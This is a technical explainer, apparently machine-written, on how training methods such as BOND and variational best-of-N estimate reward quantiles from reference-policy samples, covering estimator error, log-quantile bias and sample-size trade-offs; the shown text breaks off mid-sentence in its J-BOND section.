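# Estimating reward quantiles from reference-policy samples

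## What a reward quantile is and why training methods need it

A language model takes a prompt, the text a user submits, and generates a response one token at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting distribution over responses a policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. A separate network, the reward model, assigns a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, to each prompt and response. Developers usually fit the reward model to human judgements about which of two responses is better and then train the policy to produce responses with higher rewards.

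A reward is hard to interpret on its own, because a score of 2.3 may be poor for an easy prompt, where almost every response scores higher, and excellent for a difficult one. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined this using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. They scored 100 responses for ten random test prompts and plotted each reward against its rank within the prompt. On most prompts the points lay well off the diagonal, by an amount that depended on the prompt, so no single conversion from reward to rank would have worked for all ten.

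The reward quantile replaces a response's raw reward with the share of reference responses to the same prompt whose rewards it equals or exceeds. The reference responses are sampled from a fixed model called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In most work, this is the language model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before reinforcement learning.

### The definition, and what to do about ties

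Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The reward quantile of a response $y$ is

$$p(y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\, r(y') \le r(y) \,\right].$$

The reward quantile of $y$ is the cumulative distribution function of the reward under the reference policy, evaluated at the reward of $y$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this name, while *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calls it the quantile reward. Balashankar and colleagues call it the calibrated reward and use a different rule for ties.

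Statisticians normally use "quantile" for the inverse of this function. Their quantile at level 0.8 is the reward below which 80% of reference samples fall. We call that quantity "the reward value at a level" and reserve "quantile" for $p(y)$, which maps a response to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reference policy can produce only ten responses to some prompt, all equally likely, with rewards 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A trained policy produces a new response with reward 7.5. Eight of the ten reference rewards are no higher, so $p(y) = 0.8$, and the new response would rank third among all eleven. Conversely, the reward at level 0.8 lies between 7 and 8, since any number in that gap separates the lower eight rewards from the upper two.

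If the new response instead has a reward of 6, five reference rewards are lower and two are equal, so the quantile depends on how ties are counted. The definition above counts them fully and gives 0.7, as do Sessa and colleagues and Matrenok and colleagues. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict inequality, which excludes ties and gives 0.5. Balashankar and colleagues count each tie as half a win, which gives 0.6.

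The choice of how to count ties hardly matters when a reward model returns many decimal places, because ties are rare, but it matters a great deal for coarse rewards. Take a coding task with a pass/fail reward on which the reference policy passes half the time. A failing response gets a quantile of 0.5 if ties count fully, 0.25 if they count by half, and 0 if they do not count. The 0 causes trouble for any method that then takes a logarithm. If ties count by half, the average quantile over reference samples is always exactly one half, because two independent draws from the same policy have equal chances of beating each other.

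### Order is all that counts

Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards leaves the reward quantile unchanged, because it never changes which of two responses has the higher reward. If every reward in the example is cubed, the ten reference rewards run from 8 to 729 and the new response's reward goes from 7.5 to about 422. The same eight reference rewards are still no higher than the new response's, so $p(y)$ is still 0.8.

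Reward quantiles are useful because preference data give little information about a reward's scale. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that when developers observe a reward only through comparisons between responses, they can determine it only up to an increasing transformation. Such a transformation changes the expected reward but not the expected quantile. Amini and colleagues suggest that a rank-based objective may also be less sensitive to outliers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the invariance helps against reward hacking, in which training exploits flaws in the reward model.

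Because of this invariance, the quantile doesn't preserve the size of reward differences. A response slightly better than everything the reference policy can produce and one vastly better both get $p(y) = 1$. And if the reward model puts two responses in the wrong order, converting rewards to quantiles does not correct the mistake.

### Why reference samples have uniform quantiles

If the reward has a continuous distribution under the reference policy, ties have probability zero. The reward quantile of a response $y$ drawn from that policy is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, reference policy or reward model.

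The proof takes a few lines. Write $F$ for the cumulative distribution function of the reward, and assume that it is strictly increasing, so that it has an inverse $F^{-1}$. Then $p(y) = F(r(y))$, and for any level $a$ between 0 and 1

$$\Pr[p(y) \le a] = \Pr[r(y) \le F^{-1}(a)] = F(F^{-1}(a)) = a.$$

$F^{-1}(a)$ is the reward value below which a share $a$ of reference samples falls. A random variable that lies below $a$ with probability $a$, for every $a$, is uniform.

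The distribution of reference quantiles is therefore known in advance, whatever the shape of a prompt's reward distribution. An average over an enormous set of possible responses becomes an integral from 0 to 1. This simplification fails in the pass/fail example because $p(y)$ takes only two values. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate the probability of each value directly.

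### The best-of-N distribution

Much of the interest in reward quantiles comes from best-of-N sampling, a simple way to get better answers without training. The developer draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This works well but requires $N$ generations for every answer, so several groups have tried to train a policy whose single response follows the same distribution as the highest-reward response out of $N$.

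To do that they need a formula for the distribution. For $y$ to win, one of the $N$ draws must be $y$, and each of the other $N-1$ draws must have a reward no higher than $r(y)$. There are $N$ positions in which $y$ can turn up, its density is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and each of the other draws meets its condition with probability $p(y)$. With continuous rewards, this gives

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = N \, p(y)^{N-1} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

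The uniform distribution gives the same result. The largest of $N$ independent uniform numbers is below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so its density is the derivative, $Nu^{N-1}$.

Best-of-N thus multiplies the reference density of each response by a weight that depends only on its reward quantile. With $N = 4$, a response of median reward becomes half as likely as before, one at $p(y) = 0.8$ about twice as likely, and the best response four times as likely. Responses gain probability only if their quantile is above about 0.63. For $N = 16$ this threshold rises to about 0.83, so only about the top sixth of responses gain probability.

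Language models produce discrete strings, so the same string can appear more than once among the $N$ draws. To allow for this, Sessa and colleagues replace the factor $N$ with the sum $\sum_{i=1}^{N} [p_<(y)/p(y)]^{i-1}$, where $p_<(y)$ is the quantile without ties. The sum always lies between 1 and $N$. Gui and colleagues instead assume continuity, which they consider a mild assumption because a model can produce so many responses and each one is so improbable.

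### From the log quantile to best-of-N

Reinforcement learning arrives at the same distribution from another direction. Developers seldom maximise a reward without restraint, because the policy then tends to drift into text that exploits errors in the reward model, and to lose skills that it had before. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

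Here $R(y)$ is whatever reward the developer chooses to optimise, raw or transformed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The optimum has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R(y)/\beta}\right].$$

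This is because the objective, written in terms of $\pi^*$, equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Now take the log quantile as the reward, $R(y) = \log p(y)$. The exponential turns into a power, $e^{\log p(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1/\beta}$, and setting $\beta = 1/(N-1)$ makes this $p(y)^{N-1}$, the weight from best-of-N. The normaliser follows from the uniform distribution of reference quantiles:

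$$Z = \int_0^1 u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{1}{N}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ supplies the missing factor $N$, so the optimum is exactly the continuous best-of-N density. Choosing $N$ therefore sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-2 corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and best-of-11 to $\beta = 0.1$, so a larger $N$ weakens the penalty and permits a larger departure from the reference policy.

Amini and colleagues derive nearly the same objective from the KL divergence between the trained policy and the best-of-N distribution. They show that minimising this divergence amounts to maximising a quantity bounded below by $(N-1)$ times the expected log quantile, minus the KL penalty. Dividing this bound by $N-1$ gives the objective above, with their strict version of the quantile in place of $p(y)$. They also note that best-of-N is not in general the optimum for the raw reward; the two coincide when the log quantile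 replaces the raw reward.

### What methods build from the quantile

Some methods optimise the quantile $p(y)$ without transforming it. QRPO, for example, uses it as the target of a regression loss. The average of $p(y)$ over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate, the probability that one of its responses equals or beats one from the reference policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also uses a lemma linking win rate to the expected quantile when it analyses the effects of an imperfect reward model. With $R(y) = p(y)$, the optimal policy weights the reference policy by $e^{p(y)/\beta}$, and Gui and colleagues prove that no other policy has a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N has a win rate of $N/(N+1)$, or 80% for $N = 4$. At equal KL divergence, its win rate is always within one percentage point of the optimum,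 and the gap is largest at $N = 2$.

BOND and the method of Amini and colleagues both use the log quantile as the reward. The logarithm is steeper near zero than near one, so moving a response from quantile 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. Sessa and colleagues interpret this as stronger pressure to avoid bad responses than to find outstanding ones.

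In practice, the plain quantile and its logarithm may differ less than this suggests. Near $p(y) = 1$ the logarithm is almost the straight line $p(y) - 1$, and a small $\beta$ concentrates the optimal policy in that region. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response at quantile 0.9 receives 37% of the top response's weight under the plain quantile and 35% under the log quantile. Matrenok and colleagues prove more generally that, as $\beta$ shrinks, all smooth increasing transformations that stay finite and have a non-zero slope at the top lead to the same optimal policy, after adjusting for differences in scale. Actual optimisation may not match this theory, though, and in their preliminary experiments the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

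Other transformations suit other goals. Balashankar and colleagues consider a policy whose users will apply best-of-N after training, and find that neither the plain quantile nor its logarithm is the best reward, so they use exponentials. For best-of-4 they take $e^{10p(y)}$, which emphasises the top of the range. For safety training they assume an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst response, and they use a negative exponential such as $-e^{-10p(y)}$, which emphasises the bottom. Matrenok and colleagues allow any function $f$ of the quantile for which the normaliser $\int_0^1 e^{f(u)/\beta}\,du$ is finite. For continuous rewards the normaliser is the same for every prompt, and a developer can compute it before training starts.

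All of these formulas take $p(y)$ as given, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a real language model, because that would require adding up the reference probabilities of every possible string whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. A developer can instead draw $k$ reference samples for the prompt, score them, and estimate $p(y)$ from their rewards, with a sampling error that shrinks as $k$ grows. Sessa and colleagues point out that errors in the estimate matter more at large $N$, because the best-of-N weight raises the quantile to the power $N-1$. At $N = 16$, estimating 0.80 when the true value is 0.75 inflates the weight by a factor of about 2.6. More samples reduce the error, but each one requires a full generation and a reward evaluation, and each prompt needs its own samples because the reference distribution differs between prompts. For 10,000 training prompts, even 16 reference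 samples per prompt means generating 160,000 extra responses.

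## Counting 16 reference samples per prompt in BOND

BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, trains a policy to match the best-of-N distribution, so it needs the reward quantile of each response that the policy generates during training. Sessa and colleagues estimate it by counting. From the $k$ reference samples $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for a prompt, they take the share whose reward is no higher than that of $y$:

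$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\{r(y_i) \le r(y)\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 16 reference rewards are no higher than the reward of $y$, the estimate is 0.75. With $k = 16$ the estimate can take only 17 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0625.

### The error for a single response

Hold the prompt and the response $y$ fixed. Each comparison is then a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $p$, the true quantile, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p$, and its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$, because squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing. The $k$ tosses are independent, so their variances add up to $kp(1-p)$, and dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$:

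$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat p] = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

The counting estimate is therefore unbiased for any reward distribution. Its standard deviation is largest at the median ($p = 0.5$), where it is 0.125 for $k = 16$. About one in five estimates for a median response fall outside the range from 0.375 to 0.625. At $p = 0.9$ the standard deviation drops to 0.075.

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so keeping the error at the median to at most 0.01 requires $1.96\sqrt{0.25/k} \le 0.01$, or about 9,600 reference samples. An error of at most 0.05 requires about 385.

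### The error for all responses to a prompt

Those figures apply to one response chosen in advance. In training, the policy may produce hundreds of different responses to the same prompt, and a developer who stores the reference rewards will use the same $k$ numbers to judge all of them. Some of those responses will have rewards at which the count gives the least accurate estimate of the quantile.

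The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers this case. It bounds the largest gap between the estimated and the true distribution function over all possible rewards, and so over all responses to the prompt:

$$\Pr\left[\sup_{y} |\hat p(y) - p(y)| > \varepsilon\right] \le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) gives a short proof of a slightly stronger result. Statisticians also use the inequality outside language modelling. For example, *Nonparametric hazard rate estimation with associated kernels and minimax bandwidth choice* (2025) uses it to control the error of an estimated distribution in a study of failure rates.

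Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $k$ gives $k = \ln(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With 95% confidence, about 740 reference samples keep every estimate for a prompt within 0.05 of its true value, and about 18,400 keep them within 0.01. Sixteen samples only guarantee estimates within 0.34 at the same confidence, though the largest error is typically about 0.2.

At 16 samples per prompt, a modest training set of 5,000 prompts requires 80,000 reference samples. An accuracy of 0.05 would require 3.7 million, and an accuracy of 0.01 would require 92 million. Even then, the guarantee may fail on one prompt in twenty. To have 95% confidence that it holds on all 5,000 prompts at once, a developer would need about 2,440 samples per prompt for an accuracy of 0.05, or 12 million in total.

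The worst case is less serious because errors within a prompt are correlated. If a developer compares two responses using the same reference samples, the one with the higher reward never gets a lower count. The two counts can be equal, though, and often are near the ends of the scale.

### The two ends of the scale

If a response is at quantile 0.99, all 16 reference samples fall below it with probability $0.99^{16}$, or 0.85, and the estimate is then exactly 1. For a response at quantile 0.999, that probability is 0.98. Counting can hardly separate the two, although one in a hundred responses from the reference policy scores higher than the first and only one in a thousand scores higher than the second. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one reference sample above the response, a developer needs about 300 samples at quantile 0.99 and about 3,000 at 0.999.

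This ceiling matters more as training succeeds. A policy that matched the best-of-N distribution exactly would produce responses that beat all $k$ reference samples with probability

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\, u^k \, du = \frac{N}{N+k}.$$

With $k = 16$, a perfect best-of-4 policy would get a quantile estimate of 1 for a fifth of its responses, a perfect best-of-8 policy for a third, and a perfect best-of-16 policy for half. Those responses all have the same estimated reward, so it can't be used to rank them.

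Confusing a response at the 0.99 quantile with one at 0.999 does more harm as $N$ grows. In the best-of-8 distribution, the response at 0.999 has only about 7% more weight than the one at 0.99, so confusing them does little harm. In the best-of-100 distribution, it has almost 2.5 times the weight.

At low quantiles, a response may beat none of the 16 reference samples, which makes the estimate 0 and its logarithm minus infinity. This happens with probability $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, for a response at $p = 0.1$. The probability is 44% at $p = 0.05$ and only 1% at $p = 0.25$.

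Zero counts are mostly a problem early in training. The policy starts as the reference policy, so a new response is equally likely to take any of the 17 ranks when compared with the 16 reference samples. It ranks last, and so gets a zero count, with probability $1/17$. About 6% of the first responses would therefore get a log reward of negative infinity. A policy that had reached the best-of-8 distribution would get a zero count less than once in 700,000 responses.

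### The bias of the log quantile

The estimate $\hat p$ is right on average, but its logarithm is not. The logarithm is concave, so an estimate that is too low loses more than an equally large overestimate gains. A second-order expansion around the true quantile gives the size of the effect:

$$\log \hat p \approx \log p + \frac{\hat p - p}{p} - \frac{(\hat p - p)^2}{2p^2}.$$

On taking expectations, the middle term vanishes because $\hat p$ is unbiased, and the last term contains the variance derived above:

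$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat p] - \log p \approx -\frac{p(1-p)/k}{2p^2} = -\frac{1-p}{2kp}.$$

For $k = 16$, the bias is about $-0.03$ at the median and $-0.004$ at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.1$ the formula gives $-0.28$, but this value only makes sense if zero counts are excluded, because they make the true expectation minus infinity. In the middle of the range, the standard deviation of $\log \hat p$ is much larger than the bias. The same expansion gives a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(kp)}$, or 0.25 at the median.

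Amini and colleagues, who also take the logarithm of a count, note that it is a biased but consistent estimator, meaning that the bias disappears as $k$ grows. In a different field, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, studied the same problem in more depth. They fit models of human perception and decision-making, where $p$ is the probability that a simulated participant gives the same answer as the real one, and researchers need $\log p$ for each answer. They point out that the plain log of a count has infinite bias, because a zero count is always possible when $p < 1$. A common repair is to add one to the count and one to the number of samples:

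$$\log \frac{m+1}{k+1}, \qquad m = k\hat p.$$

With 16 samples, a zero count now gives $\log(1/17) = -2.8$ instead of minus infinity. But adding one to both the count and the sample size raises the estimate by about $(1-p)/(kp)$, twice the size of the original bias, so the leading error is as large as before but has the opposite sign. At $p = 0.1$ and $k = 16$, the corrected estimate is on average 0.31 too high. Adding one half instead of one cancels the leading error and reduces the bias at $p = 0.1$ to about 0.04.

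No such repair can remove the bias entirely, because with a fixed number of samples the expectation of any function of the count is a polynomial in $p$, and $\log p$ is not a polynomial. When $p is very low, the samples contain too little information to estimate $\log p$ well. Van Opheusden and colleagues give the example of a gambler who has lost 100 bets on a slot machine and cannot tell whether it pays out 1% of the time or 0.01%, rates that are close on a linear scale but far apart on a log scale. With the add-one repair, the bias reaches about one log unit once $p$ falls to $1/(2k)$, which is 0.03 for 16 samples.

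Their solution is to let the number of samples vary. Applied to reward quantiles, it would have a developer draw reference samples one at a time until one has a reward no higher than that of $y$. If this takes $K$ draws, the estimate is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{j},$$

or 0 if the first draw already qualifies. It is exactly unbiased. The term $1/j$ enters the sum only if the first $j$ draws all beat $y$, which has probability $(1-p)^j$, and $\sum_j (1-p)^j/j$ is the series for $-\log p$. The variance never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.6, even for the worst responses.

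The average number of draws is $1/p$, so good responses need fewer draws than bad ones. For a response at the median, eight repetitions use 16 draws on average and give a standard deviation of 0.27, close to the 0.25 of a plain count. The method would need a cap on draws at the start of training, because the expected number is infinite when quantiles are uniformly distributed. For a policy that had reached the best-of-8 distribution, the expected number would be only $8/7$. The experiments of van Opheusden and colleagues concern cognitive models, so they don't show how the estimator would behave inside reinforcement learning.

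Whether a small bias is worth this effort depends on how the estimates are used. Van Opheusden and colleagues argue that bias is the more dangerous error when many estimates are added up, since independent noise partly cancels but bias does not, and reward training adds up a great many estimates. But the bias here has mild effects. It makes low quantiles look even lower, so on average it preserves the order of the responses and only strengthens the pressure to avoid bad ones. For best-of-8 with 16 samples, a bias of $-0.03$ at the median multiplies the median response's weight by about 0.8, and that weight is already below 1% of the top response's.

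### How a large N magnifies the error

The best-of-N weight $p^{N-1}$ magnifies relative errors in the estimated quantile. For a median response with $k = 16$ and $N = 8$, an estimate one standard deviation too high is 0.625, which makes the weight $(0.625/0.5)^7 \approx 4.8$ times too large. An estimate one standard deviation too low makes it 7.5 times too small. The standard deviation of the log weight is about $7 \times 0.25 = 1.75$, which corresponds to a factor of almost six.

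These errors also don't average out in the weight itself. A power such as $p^7$ is convex, so the overestimates outweigh the underestimates, and in this example the estimated weight is on average 2.7 times the true one. Using $(N-1)\log \hat p$, as in a KL divergence, avoids this inflation but multiplies the logarithm's downward bias by $N-1$.

Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one of three reasons why $N$ is hard to choose. A very large $N$ also leads the policy to overfit the reward model and makes direct sampling from the best-of-N distribution require too much compute.

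Measuring the effect at the median overstates it, because a well-trained policy seldom produces median responses. A best-of-N policy has an average quantile of $N/(N+1)$, where the standard deviation of the log weight is roughly $(N-1)/\sqrt{kN}$. For $k = 16$, this is 0.38 at $N = 4$, 0.62 at $N = 8$ and 0.94 at $N = 16$, so at $N = 16$ a typical error still changes the weight by a factor of about 2.6. These values are approximate, since a count so close to its maximum is far from normally distributed. They still suggest that the number of reference samples should grow roughly in proportion to $N$ for the responses a well-trained policy typically produces.

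### The XSum experiments

Sessa and colleagues tested counted quantiles on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The reference policy was a T5 model, an older, fairly small Google language model, after supervised fine-tuning on the task. The reward came from another T5 model trained for natural language inference, the task of determining whether one text follows from another, so summaries that the article supports received higher rewards.

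BOND trains on a weighted sum of two KL divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}}).$$

Here $w$ is the Jeffreys weight. The forward divergence, on the left, averages over best-of-N responses. Its gradient requires no quantiles, because the developer draws $N$ reference samples, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the policy on it. The backward divergence averages over the policy's own responses. Its gradient is that of the KL-penalised objective with the log quantile as the reward, and the counting estimate supplies the quantile. To reduce noise, Sessa and colleagues subtract the average return of the other responses in the batch.

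They ran this with $N = 4$, 8 and 16 and with Jeffreys weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. In training they counted 16 reference samples per prompt. Every 500 steps they evaluated the policy, using 32 samples per prompt to estimate both divergences and the average log quantile.

For all three values of $N$, the equal mixture reduced both divergences, while training on one alone did poorly on the other. The mixture also raised the log quantiles about as much as the pure backward divergence did, and the pure forward divergence raised them less. Since the forward runs used no counted quantiles in training, the comparison is some indirect evidence that a count of 16 provides a useful signal. The two divergences also differ in other ways, because the forward one pushes the policy to cover everything that best-of-N might produce, while the backward one pushes it to concentrate on responses that best-of-N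 strongly favours.

Sessa and colleagues conclude that counting is very effective "even with a limited number of samples". Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that training with 16 samples works on this task. They did not repeat the runs with 4 or 64 samples, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the policy lost by using only 16, or whether fewer would have been enough.

The evaluation estimates each quantile from 32 reference samples, which gives a standard deviation of 0.09 at the median. For $N = 16$, the bias from taking the logarithm of this estimate makes a median response look about 0.23 further from the best-of-N distribution than it is. All the runs share this bias, so it should affect comparisons between policies of similar quality less than it affects the absolute values.

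There is a good reason why 16 samples can suffice despite the large error on each response. Reinforcement learning never relies on one estimate. It averages over many responses and prompts, and unbiased noise in the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. What matters is how much noise the counting adds to the spread that is already there. Under a policy that matches the best-of-N distribution, the true quantiles have a variance of

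$$\frac{N}{(N+1)^2(N+2)},$$

and the average counting variance is

$$\frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{N}{(N+1)(N+2)}.$$

The ratio of the variance from counting noise to the variance from real differences between responses is $(N+1)/k$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so $N = 1$, and counting with 16 samples adds an eighth to the variance of the reward. It adds just over half when the policy matches best-of-8, and at best-of-16 the counting noise is slightly larger than the real differences. By this estimate, 16 samples are more than enough for the smaller values of $N$ that Sessa and colleagues tried and barely enough for the largest.

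### The plain quantile or its logarithm

The argument about unbiased noise holds exactly only if the reward is $\hat p$ and not $\log \hat p$, and it is unclear which the XSum runs used. BOND's derivation calls for the log quantile. In the practical part of their preprint, Sessa and colleagues drop a small correction for repeated strings and set the reward to $\hat p$, without a logarithm. But when they describe J-BOND, a later variant that uses only two reference samples, they refer to the same reward as $\log \hat p$. The ICLR 2025 version keeps both formulas. Either the XSum runs optimised the plain quantile, or the printed formula omits the logarithm by mistake.

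Optimising the plain quantile would avoid the problem with zero counts and give unbiased rewards. However, the target would be slightly different and would suppress mediocre responses less strongly. For $N = 8$, a median response would receive 3% of the top response's weight instead of 0.8%.

If the runs used the logarithm, they needed a rule for zero counts, which would otherwise give infinite negative rewards. One such reward would ruin a whole batch, because it also enters the average used as the baseline for the other responses. Sessa and colleagues describe no floor, added constant or other rule. The same problem affects their evaluation, which reports average log quantiles. With 32 samples, an untrained policy would produce a zero count for about one response in 33. Anyone reproducing the results has to choose a rule, and the choice affects the penalty for the worst responses early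 in training. With 16 samples, that penalty is $-2.8$ under the add-one rule and $-3.5$ under the add-half rule.

### Keeping N small by iterating

Sessa and colleagues address the magnified error by avoiding a large $N$. Keeping the best of several best-of-$n$ responses is equivalent to best-of-N with a larger $N$. For example, the best of two best-of-2 responses is a best-of-4 response. A developer can therefore train the policy towards best-of-2 of an anchor policy, replace the anchor with the trained policy, and repeat. After $M$ perfect rounds, the policy reaches best-of-$2^M$ of the original reference.

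In each round the weight is $p$ to the first power, so it doesn't magnify errors in the estimate. Responses also reach the estimate's ceiling less often, because the comparison group improves along with the policy. A response that beats 99% of the original reference policy's output may be average for the current anchor, and 16 samples are enough to rank average responses.

On XSum, Sessa and colleagues compared this iterative version, using $n = 2$ and $n = 4$ and a new anchor every 1,000 steps, with direct training at $N = 4$, 8 and 16. The reward levelled off in the direct runs, sooner for smaller $N$, but kept rising in the iterative runs, faster for $n = 4$ than for $n = 2$. The two approaches reached about the same quantiles at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, but iteration removed the need to fix $N$ in advance.

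The drawback of updating the anchor is that the developer must generate fresh reference samples throughout training, because samples from the old anchor don't give reliable estimates of quantiles under the new one.

### Two hundred samples in variational best-of-N

Amini and colleagues developed variational best-of-N at the same time as BOND. Their method minimises only the backward divergence. It keeps the reference policy fixed, so they can estimate the distribution function for every prompt before training and look up values during it. They report that the training loop then takes no longer than ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. They used 200 reference samples per prompt in both of their experiments, compared with 16 in BOND.

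Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, given the first few words of a real review. The reward was a classifier's probability that the sentiment was positive, and there were 5,000 training prompts. They trained models at many strengths of regularisation, with $N$ from 1 to 512, and identified those with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. Of these, 50% were trained with variational best-of-N, 42% with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and no reward model, and 4% with PPO on the raw reward. When average reward replaced win rate, variational best-of-N's share was again 50% and PPO's rose to 33%, so counted quantiles were evidently accurate enough to train on.

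They also checked whether 200 samples were enough. For three prompts, they plotted the estimated log quantile with 10 to 600 samples and saw hardly any change after 200. They then compared smaller samples with a sample of 600 on all 5,000 prompts, using a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test uses the largest gap between two estimated distribution functions to determine whether chance could explain the difference. They counted the prompts with a significant difference. With 250 samples there were none, so they took the two estimates to be identical.

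The test cannot support that conclusion. Both samples come from the same reference policy, so their true distributions are always equal, and any significant difference is a false alarm. At the usual 5% level, about 5% of prompts should produce a false alarm at any sample size. The reported rate is near that level for 5 samples, at 6.14%, and then falls for larger samples. Overlap can explain the fall. If the smaller sample is part of the 600, the two estimates share data and lie closer together than independent ones would. The third column of the table gives the false-alarm rate that this overlap alone would produce, according to the standard large-sample formula. The last column gives the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound.

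| Samples | Prompts with a significant difference, as reported | Expected from overlap alone | Largest error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% | 4.7% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 4.02% | 3.9% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.14% | 1.1% | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.06% | 0.13% | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.09 |

The agreement is close enough to suggest that the falling rate reflects the overlap rather than the accuracy of the estimates. With 5 samples, the test could detect only gaps larger than about 0.6. The last column is a better guide to accuracy, and it shows an error of at most 0.10 on most prompts with 200 samples.

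A further experiment by Amini and colleagues is more informative because it measures how extra samples affect the trained model. They fixed $N = 10$, varied the number of reference samples, and trained with three random seeds for each number. Rewards and win rates generally improved with more samples, but 32 samples were already competitive with larger numbers. Generating them took ten minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. This is the most direct evidence on how many samples counting needs, and it fits the variance ratio above. For $N = 10$ and $k = 32$, counting noise adds about a third to the variance of the quantiles, while with 200 samples it would add 5%. However, the experiment covered only one easy task, with a small model and short texts.

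In their second experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with $N = 100$. At this $N$, 200 reference samples no longer distinguish well among the best responses. By the formula $N/(N+k)$, a perfect best-of-100 policy would beat all 200 with a third of its responses. To get a smooth reward, Amini and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $-ae^{-bx}$ to the estimated log quantiles instead of using the raw counts, where $x$ is the raw reward.

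The fitted curve is finite for every reward and keeps rising beyond the best reference sample, so two responses that beat all 200 still get different values. But it assumes a particular shape for the reward distribution. If $\log F(x) = -ae^{-bx}$ with positive $a$ and $b$, then $F(x) = \exp(-ae^{-bx})$, which is the Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. Above the highest reference reward, the differences between responses' values come entirely from this assumption. The resulting policy had clearly higher rewards than PPO at low sampling temperatures, where the model sticks closely to its most probable words, and a similar win rate at higher ones. Without a run on the raw counts, we don't know how much the curve contributed to these results.

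Sessa and colleagues argue that counting many samples per prompt is feasible only when there are few prompts and a developer can do the work in advance. They consider it prohibitive in training runs with millions of prompts. At 200 samples each, a million prompts would take 200 million generations before training could start, and a moving anchor would soon make those samples obsolete. They considered even 16 per prompt too many when they moved from XSum to training Google's Gemma models, because generating text is the main bottleneck in this kind of training.

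## Using two reference samples per prompt in J-BOND

J-BOND is the version of BOND that Sessa and colleagues designed for large models. For each prompt, it generates three responses, one from the policy and two from the anchor, whereas estimating the quantile by counting with 16 samples requires 17 responses.

Two samples are too few to estimate a log quantile by counting how many of them score no higher than the response. The count can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the estimated quantile is 0, 0.5 or 1 and its logarithm is minus infinity, −0.69 or 0. When the policy still equals the anchor, a third of its responses score below both samples and get minus infinity. For a median response, the estimated quantile has a standard deviation of 0.35. Sessa and colleagues consider this log estimate too noisy to be informative, so they use a cruder reward instead.

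### The reward and where the 16 comes from

Let $y'_1$ and $y'_2$ be the two anchor samples. The J-BOND reward is

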